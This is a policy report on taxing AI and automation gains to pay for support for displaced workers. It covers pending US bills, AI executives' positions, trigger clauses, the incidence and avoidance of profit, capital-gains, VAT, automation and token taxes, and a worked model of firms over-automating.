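| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, Foushee, Jacobs) | Public jobs | Introduced in August; sent to two House committees |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Yearly dividend and public services | Text released in June; no co-sponsors in late September |
| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | Unemployment benefits and training | Introduced in September with no co-sponsors |
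| National Workforce Transition Fund Act (Warner) | Help with changing jobs | Text dated July |
| AI revenue tax (Schatz) | Retraining and subsidised public jobs | In preparation in February |
| AI Dividend (Bores) | Direct payments, training and AI oversight | Campaign plan; Bores lost the primary in June |

None of these had become law by early December. The Casar bill has been referred to the committees on education and workforce and on taxation (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

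### What the AI executives support

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats a basic income as a last resort. He would begin with better data on job losses, then wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He would turn to long-term support, such as a basic income, only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, and would fund it through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

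Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* that Anthropic's policy framework has three stages, for unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. At 10 per cent the priority would still be larger unemployment benefits, according to Anthropic's summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. American unemployment has been above 10 per cent only twice since the 1940s, in 1982–83 and in 2020, so the plan's basic income would apply only in conditions that no living American worker has experienced for long.

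Sam Altman of OpenAI once put $14 million into testing a basic income, but in April 2026 Nicholson quoted him as no longer believing in it "as much". Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman told The Atlantic in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. He now prefers to give citizens a stake in AI through a public wealth fund or a personal share of computing power. That would tie their income to the AI industry's performance, so a fall in AI share prices could cut the payment in the same year that it put people out of work.

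Elon Musk's proposal is more generous but less specific. He expects machines to make work optional within 10 to 20 years and wants the federal government to provide a "universal high income" through regular cheques, but no bill in Congress would do this.

Together, these statements make an AI-funded payment sound more likely than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes or ownership schemes before Congress.

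### Who would fight the tax, and who would fight for it

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Semafor that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget, to address a collapse in jobs that nobody has yet seen. That is the gross cost. Bourne also expects people to move into other work as machines improve, because people will still be relatively better at some tasks.

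Nicholson, who writes about Britain, objects that the extra cash would push up prices for housing and care, where supply can't grow quickly. A payment funded by taxes adds less to total spending than one funded by borrowing. But people on low incomes would spend more of the money on rent than AI investors would, so the objection is partly right where homes are scarce.

Not all Republicans reject sharing the gains. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* reports that Senator Rick Scott opposed anything "called a tax", while Senator Josh Hawley was open to discussing the automation tax Sanders was planning. President Trump has talked of giving the public "pieces" of the AI companies. *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Morales, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out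 cash. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets or better pay to begin with, instead of topping up their incomes later.

Public ownership has supporters in the White House, in the Senate and at OpenAI, but they want different things. Sanders wants the public to hold voting shares so that it can block company decisions that destroy jobs. Trump described the companies as "giving back", which could mean a small voluntary contribution with no voting rights.

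Bores's campaign shows how much money this fight can attract. Leading the Future, a political spending group whose donors include an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. A group linked to Anthropic spent about $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reports that Bores trailed Lasher by 39 per cent to 35 with most votes counted. The result doesn't show that voters rejected the dividend, because Bores had more outside money behind him than against him and the industry first opposed him over an AI safety law he had passed in Albany.

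James Talarico, a Democrat, won his Texas Senate race with an AI dividend in his platform. Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, quotes him demanding "our royalty checks" for the human work that AI companies had used. But his party gained seven Senate seats in the same election, so his victory alone is weak evidence of support for the dividend.

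Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). That is enough to pass a tax through reconciliation if nearly all of them agree, but six votes short of the 60 that other Senate bills need. Until January 2029, an AI tax would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. An override would take about 35 House Republicans and 13 more senators in addition to every Democrat.

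Large unions are campaigning for other policies, and no organisation of comparable size is campaigning for a basic income. The American Federation of Teachers and the main union of state and local government employees back the Casar bill, which would create the kinds of jobs their members do. The Teamsters want to keep a human driver in every truck, which would also reduce the savings from automation that could be taxed. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a driver, by 36 to 2 in the state senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill the following year.

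### Passing a law before the jobs go

A trigger clause starts a programme without a new vote when an official statistic reaches a set level. Congress already has models for such a clause. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would start extra unemployment help when national unemployment averaged at least 5.5 per cent over three months, and end it when the average fell below that. One of Schatz's planned bills would start a government-wide response after two quarters of unemployment above 5.5 per cent.

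Bores compares acting now to buying fire insurance before the fire. He says the public will find it far harder to demand a stake in AI companies once those companies have captured the gains. He is clearly right about his warrants, which are cheap only while the companies' success is still in doubt. Amodei adds that Congress can take several years to act, and AI can change completely in that time.

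Bourne would wait for evidence, and there isn't much yet. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, insists that the disruption has not shown up, while the company's chief executive warns that it is coming fast. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democrat John Hickenlooper want to improve federal data first, and experts told a Senate subcommittee in July that AI might change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on these impacts in the year to March 2026, and better data is among their main aims.

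Congress can move fast when a crisis is obvious. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for cheques of $1,200 and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. That helps the case for waiting, but only if automation causes a sudden crisis. If companies shrink by not filling vacancies, the job losses may never become obvious enough to prompt such a fast response.

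An unemployment trigger could also miss large job losses from automation. The rate was 4 per cent in November. If all 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers lost their jobs at once and none found another, the rate would rise by about 1.2 points, in a labour force of roughly 170 million, which would not be enough to set off a trigger at 5.5 per cent. The trigger would also miss drivers who took worse-paid work and young people who stopped looking for a job. But an ordinary recession would set it off. Unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent from mid-2008 until early 2015 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

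Bores also suggests triggering the payment after a lasting fall in the share of people working or looking for work, squeezed wages in affected industries, or fast productivity growth without new jobs. His article gives no figures for any of these triggers. The share of people working or looking for work also falls as the population ages and more people retire. A drafter could avoid that problem by using the share of 25- to 54-year-olds who have a job, averaged over a year, with a separate measure for people under 25, who have had the most trouble so far. The payment should also stop at a lower level of distress than the one that starts it, or families could gain and lose it several times in two years.

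A pure trigger collects no money until people already need it. The Casar bill deals with this by taxing from the start at a low rate. The tax could raise a lot even if few jobs are lost, because companies could sell a great deal of AI that helps workers without replacing them, and would owe the tax on all of it. Serena Booth, one of the bill's academic supporters, overlooks this when she says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses. Taxing early therefore has a cost, but at 2 or 3 per cent it is modest.

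On balance, passing a trigger for payments now is better than waiting, provided it is based on work and pay rather than unemployment alone. Even then, legislators can set the threshold so high that payments never start, and a later Congress can cut the amount, as Alaska's politicians did despite a formula already in law.

### Whether workers keep their leverage

Bores's warning about a closing window rests on the growing power of AI companies. A related argument is that workers are losing power. In the early factories of the industrial revolution, owners could easily replace unskilled workers who went on strike, and wages hardly rose for decades. As the work required more skill, strikes became costly, unions grew, and workers used this power to press for the vote and better conditions. If machines can do the work, strikes would again put less pressure on owners. A government that had relied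 on taxes from wages would also depend more on a few large companies, and might listen to them more.

People who lose their jobs can still vote, however. Retired Americans produce little that employers need, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because older people vote in large numbers and feel they have earned the money. Alaskans also won their dividend without threatening to strike. Displaced workers would be in a weaker position than retirees, because they would be seeking a new payment rather than defending an existing one. Some of them may not vote at all, as Golin and Rauh's experiment suggests.

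Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary whom Knight quotes, hopes AI leaders will see how much they need customers with money to spend. But a company that pays the tax bears the full cost, while its rivals share the extra sales. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay, even if all would benefit from better-off customers.

Workers will probably lose bargaining power at work well before they lose influence in elections, and at different times in different jobs. Clerks in many offices already have no union and little to bargain with. Truck drivers can still hold up most of the country's freight, since only a few dozen trucks run without them. If the Teamsters ever want to accept driverless trucks in return for a share of the savings, they will get better terms while carriers still need drivers.

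## Choosing whom and what to tax

When a machine replaces a worker, the saving can go to the company that uses the machine, the company that sells it, the seller's engineers, or customers through lower prices. A tax on the gains from automation works only if it reaches whoever keeps the money. Competition can leave the employer that cut the jobs with very little of the saving, even though voters may think of that employer as the winner.

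### Who keeps the saving in freight

Aurora's planned price of 85 cents a mile comes to $170,000 a year for a truck that replaces two drivers, and leaves the carrier a saving of up to $30,000. But a carrier that kept its old prices would lose loads to rivals with the same trucks. Freight rates would fall until the saving had passed to the businesses that ship goods and, if those businesses also compete hard, to shoppers. Rival developers could then undercut Aurora. The last row assumes they push the system's price down to 30 cents a mile.

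| Yearly saving on one truck | Developer receives | Carrier keeps | Customers save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's planned price, freight rates unchanged | $170,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Carriers compete on price | $170,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Developers compete too | $60,000 | $0 | $140,000 |

The 21 per cent federal tax on company profits would raise $6,300 from the carrier in the first row and nothing in the other two rows. It may raise nothing from the developer either. Aurora spends about a hundred times its revenue on research and can deduct its losses from later profits. Much of a research budget goes to engineers' pay, so well-paid staff are probably among the first to gain.

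When an automated truck replaces two drivers, the government loses about $18,000 a year in payroll taxes if they find no other work. This assumes both earned average pay, taxed at 15.3 per cent including the employer's half.

Europe's experience with factory robots suggests that automation doesn't always increase the profits a government can tax. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) covers 19 EU countries from 1995 to 2016. Before 2007, the spread of robots was correlated with lower income from capital and lower tax revenue, though this doesn't show that robots caused either. The correlation weakened after 2008.

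Opponents of robot taxes welcome the lower prices that automation brings. In an opinion article, The Korea Times (2025) argues that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, which creates other jobs. If so, most of the gain goes to millions of shoppers, and a tax on high earners and corporations will miss it.

Large profits last only where something holds competitors back, such as a patent, unique data, or the cost of building a rival system. Economists call such profits rents, meaning returns above what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that the owners of AI models collect a rent worth about an eighth of a country's output, and about a quarter if their pricing power grows. These assumed figures illustrate how much the revenue from a profits tax depends on whether AI ends up with a few sellers or many.

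### Company profits, and where companies report them

The corporate tax applies to revenue minus expenses. Shareholders bear most of it, but workers bear some if the tax reduces investment and so slows wage growth. The Congressional Budget Office assigns three quarters of the burden to owners of capital and a quarter to workers. When the profit is a rent, owners probably bear nearly all of the tax, because they would make the investment even with the tax.

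An excess-profits tax targets rents directly by taxing only returns above a set level. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that governments could require companies to report their AI profits separately or run their AI business as a subsidiary. Companies would then have an incentive to book costs in that subsidiary and income elsewhere.

A high profit may also be a reward for taking a risk. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $1.5 billion, so the investors gain $500 million overall. A 50 per cent tax on the winner's $1.4 billion profit takes $700 million and leaves the investors with a $200 million loss. A tax on rents therefore has to give relief for failures as well as tax successes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, say this is difficult in practice.

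Companies can also move profits abroad without moving staff or customers. Suppose an AI company's British subsidiary sells £100 million of subscriptions and has local costs of £30 million. It pays £65 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to use the model. Britain taxes the remaining £5 million at 25 per cent and collects £1.25 million, instead of the £17.5 million it would collect without the fee. Tax authorities can challenge the fee if an unrelated company would have paid less, but few comparable sales exist for a unique AI model.

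The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, reduces the reward for doing this. It covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15 per cent in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, the other countries where the group operates can. In the example, the sister company would owe up to £9.75 million on the £65 million, so the group's tax saving could fall from £16.25 million to £6.5 million. But none of the £9.75 million would go to Britain, where the customers are.

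The agreement also has a large gap, because in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect the difference. Low-tax countries can still charge these groups their own top-up. The United States separately taxes its companies' foreign profits at a minimum of 12.6 to 14 per cent, well below the 21 per cent it charges at home.

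A country that imports its AI can instead tax sales of the AI or the licence fees paid abroad for it. A 2 per cent digital services tax on the British subsidiary's sales would raise £2 million, and a 10 per cent withholding tax on its licence fee would raise £6.5 million, however little profit the subsidiary reported. The company may raise its prices in response to the sales tax. Tax treaties often rule out the withholding tax, and Britain's treaty with the United States sets the rate on such fees at zero.

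*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recommends almost the opposite approach for the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies. The rent stays in the country, but the problem is that a few Americans own it. The government can tax them through progressive income and wealth taxes.

### How lightly the United States taxes machines

Many proposals start from the complaint that American law taxes workers heavily and machines hardly at all. The usual measure for machines is the marginal effective tax rate, the share of the return on a new investment that taxes will take over its life:

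effective rate = (return before tax − return after tax) ÷ return before tax

The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts companies' marginal effective tax rate at 3.3 per cent on equipment and 1.8 per cent on software under the tax law passed in 2025. The rate on research and development is minus 47.2 per cent, a subsidy. At these rates, an investor who wants a 5 per cent return after tax needs about 5.2 per cent before tax from a robot, but only 3.4 per cent from research.

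These rates are low because companies can deduct the whole cost of most equipment and software in the year they buy it, a rule known as full expensing. They can also deduct interest, so equipment bought entirely with borrowed money has a rate of minus 21.2 per cent.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), the best-known comparison of US taxes on labour and capital, argued that taxing labour more heavily leads companies to automate too much. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reports the paper's estimates for the 2000s and 2010s as an average tax rate of 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment, software and buildings. Brookings' summary of the paper puts the labour rate above 28.5 per cent. The 2025 law left payroll tax rates unchanged, so the gap between labour and equipment and software is probably at least as wide today.

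With a 25 per cent tax on labour, an employer pays $133 for every $100 that a worker takes home. With a 3.3 per cent tax on equipment, a company has to earn $103 for every $100 that reaches the investors in that equipment. But the labour tax applies to the whole wage, while the equipment tax applies only to the investors' return, which is a small part of what the equipment costs.

A $500,000 robot that lasts ten years loses $50,000 of value a year. If investors want a 5 per cent return after tax, it must earn about $13,000 more each year to cover that return and the tax on it. Raising its effective tax rate from 3.3 to 25 per cent adds less than $4,000, or 6 per cent, to a yearly cost of about $63,000. Removing a 25 per cent tax on labour would cut the cost of employing a worker by a quarter for the same take-home pay. Changes to payroll taxes can therefore affect the choice between a person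 and a machine much more, though they also cost far more revenue.

Cato Institute (2026) rejects the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. The largest companies may also get less from the 2025 law than the averages suggest, because they face a separate 15 per cent minimum tax on the profits they report to shareholders. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, points out in *Corporate Investment Is Undermined by Tax Rules* that Meta reported a tax rate of 30 per cent for 2025. That rate overstates what Meta paid that year because it includes a charge for future tax savings that the company may never be able to use.

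Large profits are also still taxed when the tax rate on new machines is low. Under full expensing, a company deducts the whole cost of a machine immediately. The ordinary return on the machine is then effectively untaxed, but any profit above that, the rent, is taxed at the full rate. Suppose the tax rate is 21 per cent and a company buys a machine for $100. The deduction cuts its tax bill by $21, so the machine costs it $79. If the machine brings in $105 a year later, the company pays $22.05 in tax and keeps $82.95, a 5 per cent return on its $79, the same as it would earn without the tax. If the machine brings in $200, the government collects $42, twice what it gave up.

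The US corporate tax with full expensing is close to the tax on rents that Korinek and Lockwood favour in theory, except that their version would end the deduction for interest. Lawmakers could move towards that version by keeping full expensing, ending the interest deduction on new borrowing, and raising the 21 per cent rate. These changes would collect more from exceptional profits while discouraging few ordinary investments.

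### Top incomes and capital gains

A tax on high incomes covers the pay of engineers and executives, which a tax on company profits misses because companies deduct pay when calculating profit. The top federal rate is 37 per cent on wages and 23.8 per cent on gains from shares held for more than a year. High earners usually bear the tax themselves, although companies competing for scarce engineers may raise their pay to offset part of it.

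Shareholders can avoid capital gains tax by not selling. If a founder's stake grows from $1 billion to $2 billion, the founder owes nothing on the gain until selling the shares, and can borrow against them instead. When the founder dies, the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at that day's price, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain, though the estate tax may apply. Raising the capital gains rate without changing this rule gives owners more reason to keep their shares. Taxing gains at death, or each year for the largest fortunes, would collect much more tax on them.

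Even a well-designed capital gains tax misses many shareholders. Pension funds and university endowments don't pay it, and most foreign investors owe no US tax when they sell American shares. The corporate tax reaches all of them, which is a good reason to use both taxes.

People can also move to avoid a tax. Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* reports that Governor Newsom opposed a California-only wealth tax because it would drive entrepreneurs out of the state. A national tax is harder to escape by moving, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* draws on European research to estimate how owners would respond. Under its assumptions, a 2 per cent yearly wealth tax would lead them to hide or reclassify about 1.5 per cent of their taxable wealth and to move about 4 per cent of household shareholdings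 abroad. Those losses would be far too small to cancel out the revenue.

### Sales taxes and value added

A value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that each business charges on what it sells, deducting the tax it paid on what it bought. The final customer can't reclaim the tax. If competition passes the savings from driverless trucks on to shoppers, a VAT can recover some of that gain.

A tax on spending also reaches wealth that the income tax has missed. For example, a founder who never sells a share still pays VAT on a yacht bought with borrowed money. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. If the spending tax rate is t, the equivalent rate on both is t ÷ (1 + t), so a 25 per cent VAT is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth.

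They expect taxes on spending to become the main source of revenue if AI takes over most work, because wages could no longer carry the load. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

where ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the maximum is 46 per cent of output. If the labour share halves to 30 per cent, the maximum falls to 26 per cent.

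The drawback of VAT is that displaced workers pay it too. At a rate of 10 per cent, a former driver who spends all of a $40,000 income pays about $3,600, or 9 per cent of that income. An executive who earns $10 million and spends $1 million pays 0.9 per cent, at least until the rest is spent. The driver still comes out ahead if the basic income is more than $4,000 a year.

VAT does little to discourage investment, because businesses get back the tax on their machines. People avoid it by buying abroad, paying in cash, or doing more for themselves at home. Higher rates make avoidance more tempting. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing every American tax with a tax on spending would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

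### Is a spreadsheet a robot?

An automation tax charges a company for each task or job it hands to a machine. The company pays at first and then tries to pass the cost on to its customers. This tax is harder to write into law than any of the others, because the law has to define what counts as a machine that replaces a person.

*I Robot*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, treats any machine that can duplicate human physical or mental skills as a robot. That covers a spreadsheet, which adds columns clerks once added by hand. It also covers the water wheel and the cotton gin, which, according to the article, replaced fifty labourers with one machine and a horse. A narrower law could tax only machines with moving arms, but it would then tax Amazon's warehouse robots and not the software that threatens the jobs of about 7 million clerks.

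AI is also hard to define. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as an AI developer, and whether the test should be the model's design, its size, or the computing power used to train it. Any such definition would soon be out of date, and companies would redesign or relabel their products to avoid the tax. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing things that already appear in accounts, such as profits, sales or electricity. They also suggest that any product advertised as AI be taxed as AI.

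A tax on lost jobs instead of machines would miss some of the work that automation replaces. A company that laid off 20 bookkeepers would pay, but a new competitor using the same software would pay nothing because it had never hired any. Amazon could refit the Stone Mountain warehouse, let 1,200 people leave and blame the smaller workforce on slow sales. And nobody can count how many people a warehouse that has always had robots would otherwise have hired.

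*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much paperwork a precise tax on the gains from automation would need. Every robot or AI agent above a certain size would have a record of its owner, location, tasks, output and energy use. For each piece of work, a ledger would divide the value created among people, AI, robots, data and other capital. A formula with five surcharges and four deductions would then set each company's rate. Nobody has tested the scheme. If a clerk and an AI agent close a company's accounts together, the company and the tax office could argue for years over how much of the value came from each.

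### What South Korea really changed

South Korea has never charged anyone for owning or using a robot, although supporters and opponents of automation taxes both cite it as the first country to have one. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported in August 2017 that the government planned to shrink a tax break for companies that invest in automation equipment. WARC gives the tax break as 3 to 7 per cent, depending on the size of the company, and the planned cut as up to two percentage points. On a $100,000 robot, a two-point cut costs the buyer $2,000.

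In *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where the 2018 change affected many companies. According to ITIF (2026), which opposes robot taxes, the study showed 28 per cent fewer robot installations than in the same industries in Japan. Only companies with easy access to money hired more people instead, and the average effect on employment was not statistically significant. ITIF also says the tax break for large companies fell from 7 to 3 per cent, but in the 2017 reports those were the rates for companies of different sizes.

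A fall of 28 per cent is surprisingly large for a price rise of about 2 per cent. South Korean companies may have rushed to buy robots before the tax break shrank, or Japan may have had an unusually good few years. The study is evidence that companies notice such changes, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a real robot tax would do.

South Korea still subsidises companies that buy machines. Its general investment tax credit is now 1 per cent for large companies, 5 per cent for medium-sized ones and 10 per cent for small ones, with a further 3 per cent for increases in investment, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*.

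### Taxes on the use of AI

A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, and AI companies usually bill business customers by the number of tokens their models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks (2026)* proposes adding a percentage tax to that bill, so a 10 per cent tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. The AI company would pay the tax to the government, but its customers would probably bear most of it unless competition forced the company to absorb some.

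Charging a percentage of the price avoids several problems with a fixed charge per token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* summarises the objections of Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could halve the count without changing the service. The price of a token has also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be far too high or, if it were tied to the price, worth almost nothing. Friedman's other main objection, which applies to both kinds of charge, is that a tax paid only by American AI companies makes foreign ones more attractive. Collecting the tax where the customer is, as the token tax paper proposes, would treat American and foreign companies alike. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, admits that payments to foreign providers are harder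 to track but thinks the problem can be solved.

Large companies can also avoid the token tax by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers instead of buying tokens. Faivre and Cen suggest combining the token tax with a tax on the electricity that data centres use, though that would also tax computing unrelated to AI.

The hardest choice is whether businesses should pay a tax on AI use. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt them, as VAT does, so that the tax doesn't make production more expensive. But their version would tax people who use a chatbot at home and not a company that replaces a clerk with an AI agent. Rajan would tax business use, starting at a low rate, to make up for the payroll taxes that companies pay on workers but not on AI.

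According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Amodei has suggested a 3 per cent levy on the use of AI models, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has suggested a 10 per cent surcharge on tokens. Either would replace very little of the payroll tax lost when AI takes over a job. A clerk earning $45,000 and the clerk's employer together pay about $6,900 a year in payroll taxes. If an AI agent does the same work for $5,000 of tokens, a 3 per cent tax raises $150 and a 10 per cent tax raises $500. Replacing the lost payroll tax would require a rate of about 138 per cent, and every hospital and laboratory that uses AI without replacing anyone would also have to pay it.

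### Public shares in AI companies

A government can also collect some of the gains by owning part of the companies. It can buy shares, accept them in return for public money, or require companies to hand them over as a tax. If a company with 100 million shares issues another 100 million to a public wealth fund, the fund owns half and the existing shareholders bear the whole cost, because each of their shares now represents half as much of the company. Nobody has to estimate what the company is worth, so it is easier to tax a private firm with no share price and no profit.

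Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to make the public "a co-owner of AI". Korinek and Lockwood value a fund of shares as insurance, because it would grow as tax revenue from wages shrank if AI took over most work. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little but workers keep their jobs.

A surprise tax on existing shares doesn't discourage investments already made, but it may discourage new ones, since investors will wonder whether the government will do it again. Founders could also set up new companies abroad or keep their sales below the tax threshold. Syed and colleagues propose a milder version, in which companies that receive large public research grants, computing time or contracts give the fund between 1 and 5 per cent of their shares. Investors would accept that more easily because the company gets something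 in return, but companies that received no such support would owe nothing.

The return on shares in AI developers also depends on where the profits from automation end up. If competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers, as it may in freight, the fund could own half of an industry that makes little profit.

### Do these taxes slow useful investment?

Opponents argue that a tax on AI or machines makes everyone poorer by slowing the investment that raises productivity. PYMNTS reports that Restrepo, who co-wrote the study of the American bias towards automation, warned that a tax on computing power would be too blunt. He said it would raise the cost of discovering drugs, forecasting the weather and detecting fraud, and could push AI development overseas. Tax Foundation objects to bills from Senators Warner and Wyden that would deny full expensing to certain AI data centres.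 It argues that the bills could drive construction abroad and that they draw an arbitrary line between one building full of computers and another.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the last tasks a company automates save it very little but still displace workers, so society loses little if people keep doing them. Self-checkout machines are the usual example, since the customer does the cashier's work. The Tax Foundation responds in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that self-checkout frees cashiers to do something more useful. That is true if the shop has other work for them. In either case, a tax office can't tell a barely useful machine from a very useful one.

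It is better to choose taxes that do not discourage ordinary investment, such as a well-designed tax on rents or a tax on consumers' spending. Even the Tax Foundation accepts part of this argument. Its experts, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, consider taxing the profits from AI a better way to capture its gains than taxing data centres. They would disagree with most supporters of a basic income about the tax rate.

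Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are arguing over which tax to use before settling what it is for. If the aim is to tax those who gain from automation, the best foundation is a higher tax on company profits that keeps full expensing, together with a capital gains tax that owners can't escape by holding their shares until they die. If most of the savings from automation reach shoppers, those two taxes will raise too little and the plan will also need a tax on spending, which its supporters should admit from the start. An automation tax is the weakest choice for raising money because companies can easily dispute what it covers.

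| Tax | Who probably ends up paying | Main way to avoid it | Aim it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits, with full expensing | Shareholders, and workers to a lesser extent | Reporting profits in low-tax countries | Taking a share of exceptional AI profits |
| Top incomes and capital gains | Executives, engineers and founders | Never selling shares | Reducing inequality among people |
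| Value-added tax | Everyone who spends, including displaced workers | Cash sales and purchases abroad | Raising large, steady revenue when savings go to shoppers |
| Digital services or withholding tax | Local customers and foreign owners | Tax treaties | Collecting revenue in countries that import AI |
| Automation tax | Companies that use machines, then their customers | Relabelling machines, or never hiring anyone | Slowing the replacement of workers |
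| Token tax on business use | Companies that use AI, then their customers | Running models on their own computers | Replacing a little of the lost payroll tax |
| Public shares in AI companies | Existing shareholders | Starting new companies abroad | Insuring the public in case AI takes over most work |

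## Deciding whether the tax should slow automation

Companies can avoid a tax by doing less of whatever is taxed. This is a problem if the tax is meant to raise money, but it is the goal if the tax is meant to change what companies do. An automation tax is a poor source of revenue, but it might still be worth having if companies would otherwise automate too much.

Economists call a charge for harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A factory that pays for every tonne of waste it puts into a river will put in less, and the tax has succeeded even if it collects little. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax That Gets Us*, would let companies avoid an automation tax by sharing the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices, or payments to the workers they displace. If every company did so, the tax would raise nothing, and a basic income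 that relied on it would have no funding.

### Seven firms that lose customers by replacing workers

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, argues that companies automate too much. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Each company ignores that part of the harm, so together they automate more than is good even for their owners.

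The model has one industry of identical firms. People do all the tasks at first, and each firm chooses what share of the tasks, α, to automate. The inputs below come from one of the paper's illustrations and don't describe any real industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of a machine doing the task | 0.3 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
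| η | Share of a displaced worker's wage that a new job or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| k | Friction, or how quickly it gets harder to automate the next task | 1 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 |

Automating a task saves the firm s = w − c = 0.7. The displaced worker loses 0.7 of a wage after benefits or a new job, and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry's sales therefore fall by

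ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35

The seven firms share this loss equally. The firm that automated the task loses 0.05, and the other six lose 0.30 between them.

Friction stops firms from automating everything. They start with the easiest tasks, which cost almost nothing to hand over. Once a firm has automated half its tasks, the next one costs 0.5 to fit in. The firm continues until the next task would gain it nothing:

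s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65

If the firms chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole 0.35 of lost sales and automate only 35 per cent of tasks (0.7 − 0.35). Workers' income would then be 75.5 per cent of the original wage bill, compared with 54.5 per cent when firms automate 65 per cent of tasks. Owners are also worse off at 65 per cent, because automation adds only 1.6 per cent of the original wage bill to their profits instead of 6.1 per cent. But an agreement to limit automation would not last, because any firm could earn more by breaking it.

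A tax of 0.30 per automated task makes each firm pay for the sales the other six lose when it automates. Firms then stop automating at 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.35 of tasks, which is the joint optimum. The tax raises 0.30 × 0.35, or 10.5 per cent of the original wage bill. Displaced workers still lose wages worth 24.5 per cent of that bill (0.7 × 0.35), so the revenue would cover less than half of their loss.

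A drafter who ignored firms' response to the tax would estimate revenue at 19.5 per cent (0.30 times the original 65 per cent), almost twice the true figure. Raising the rate would not close the gap, because the most the tax can raise in this example is about 10.6 per cent, at a rate of 0.325. At a rate of 0.65, nobody automates and the tax raises nothing.

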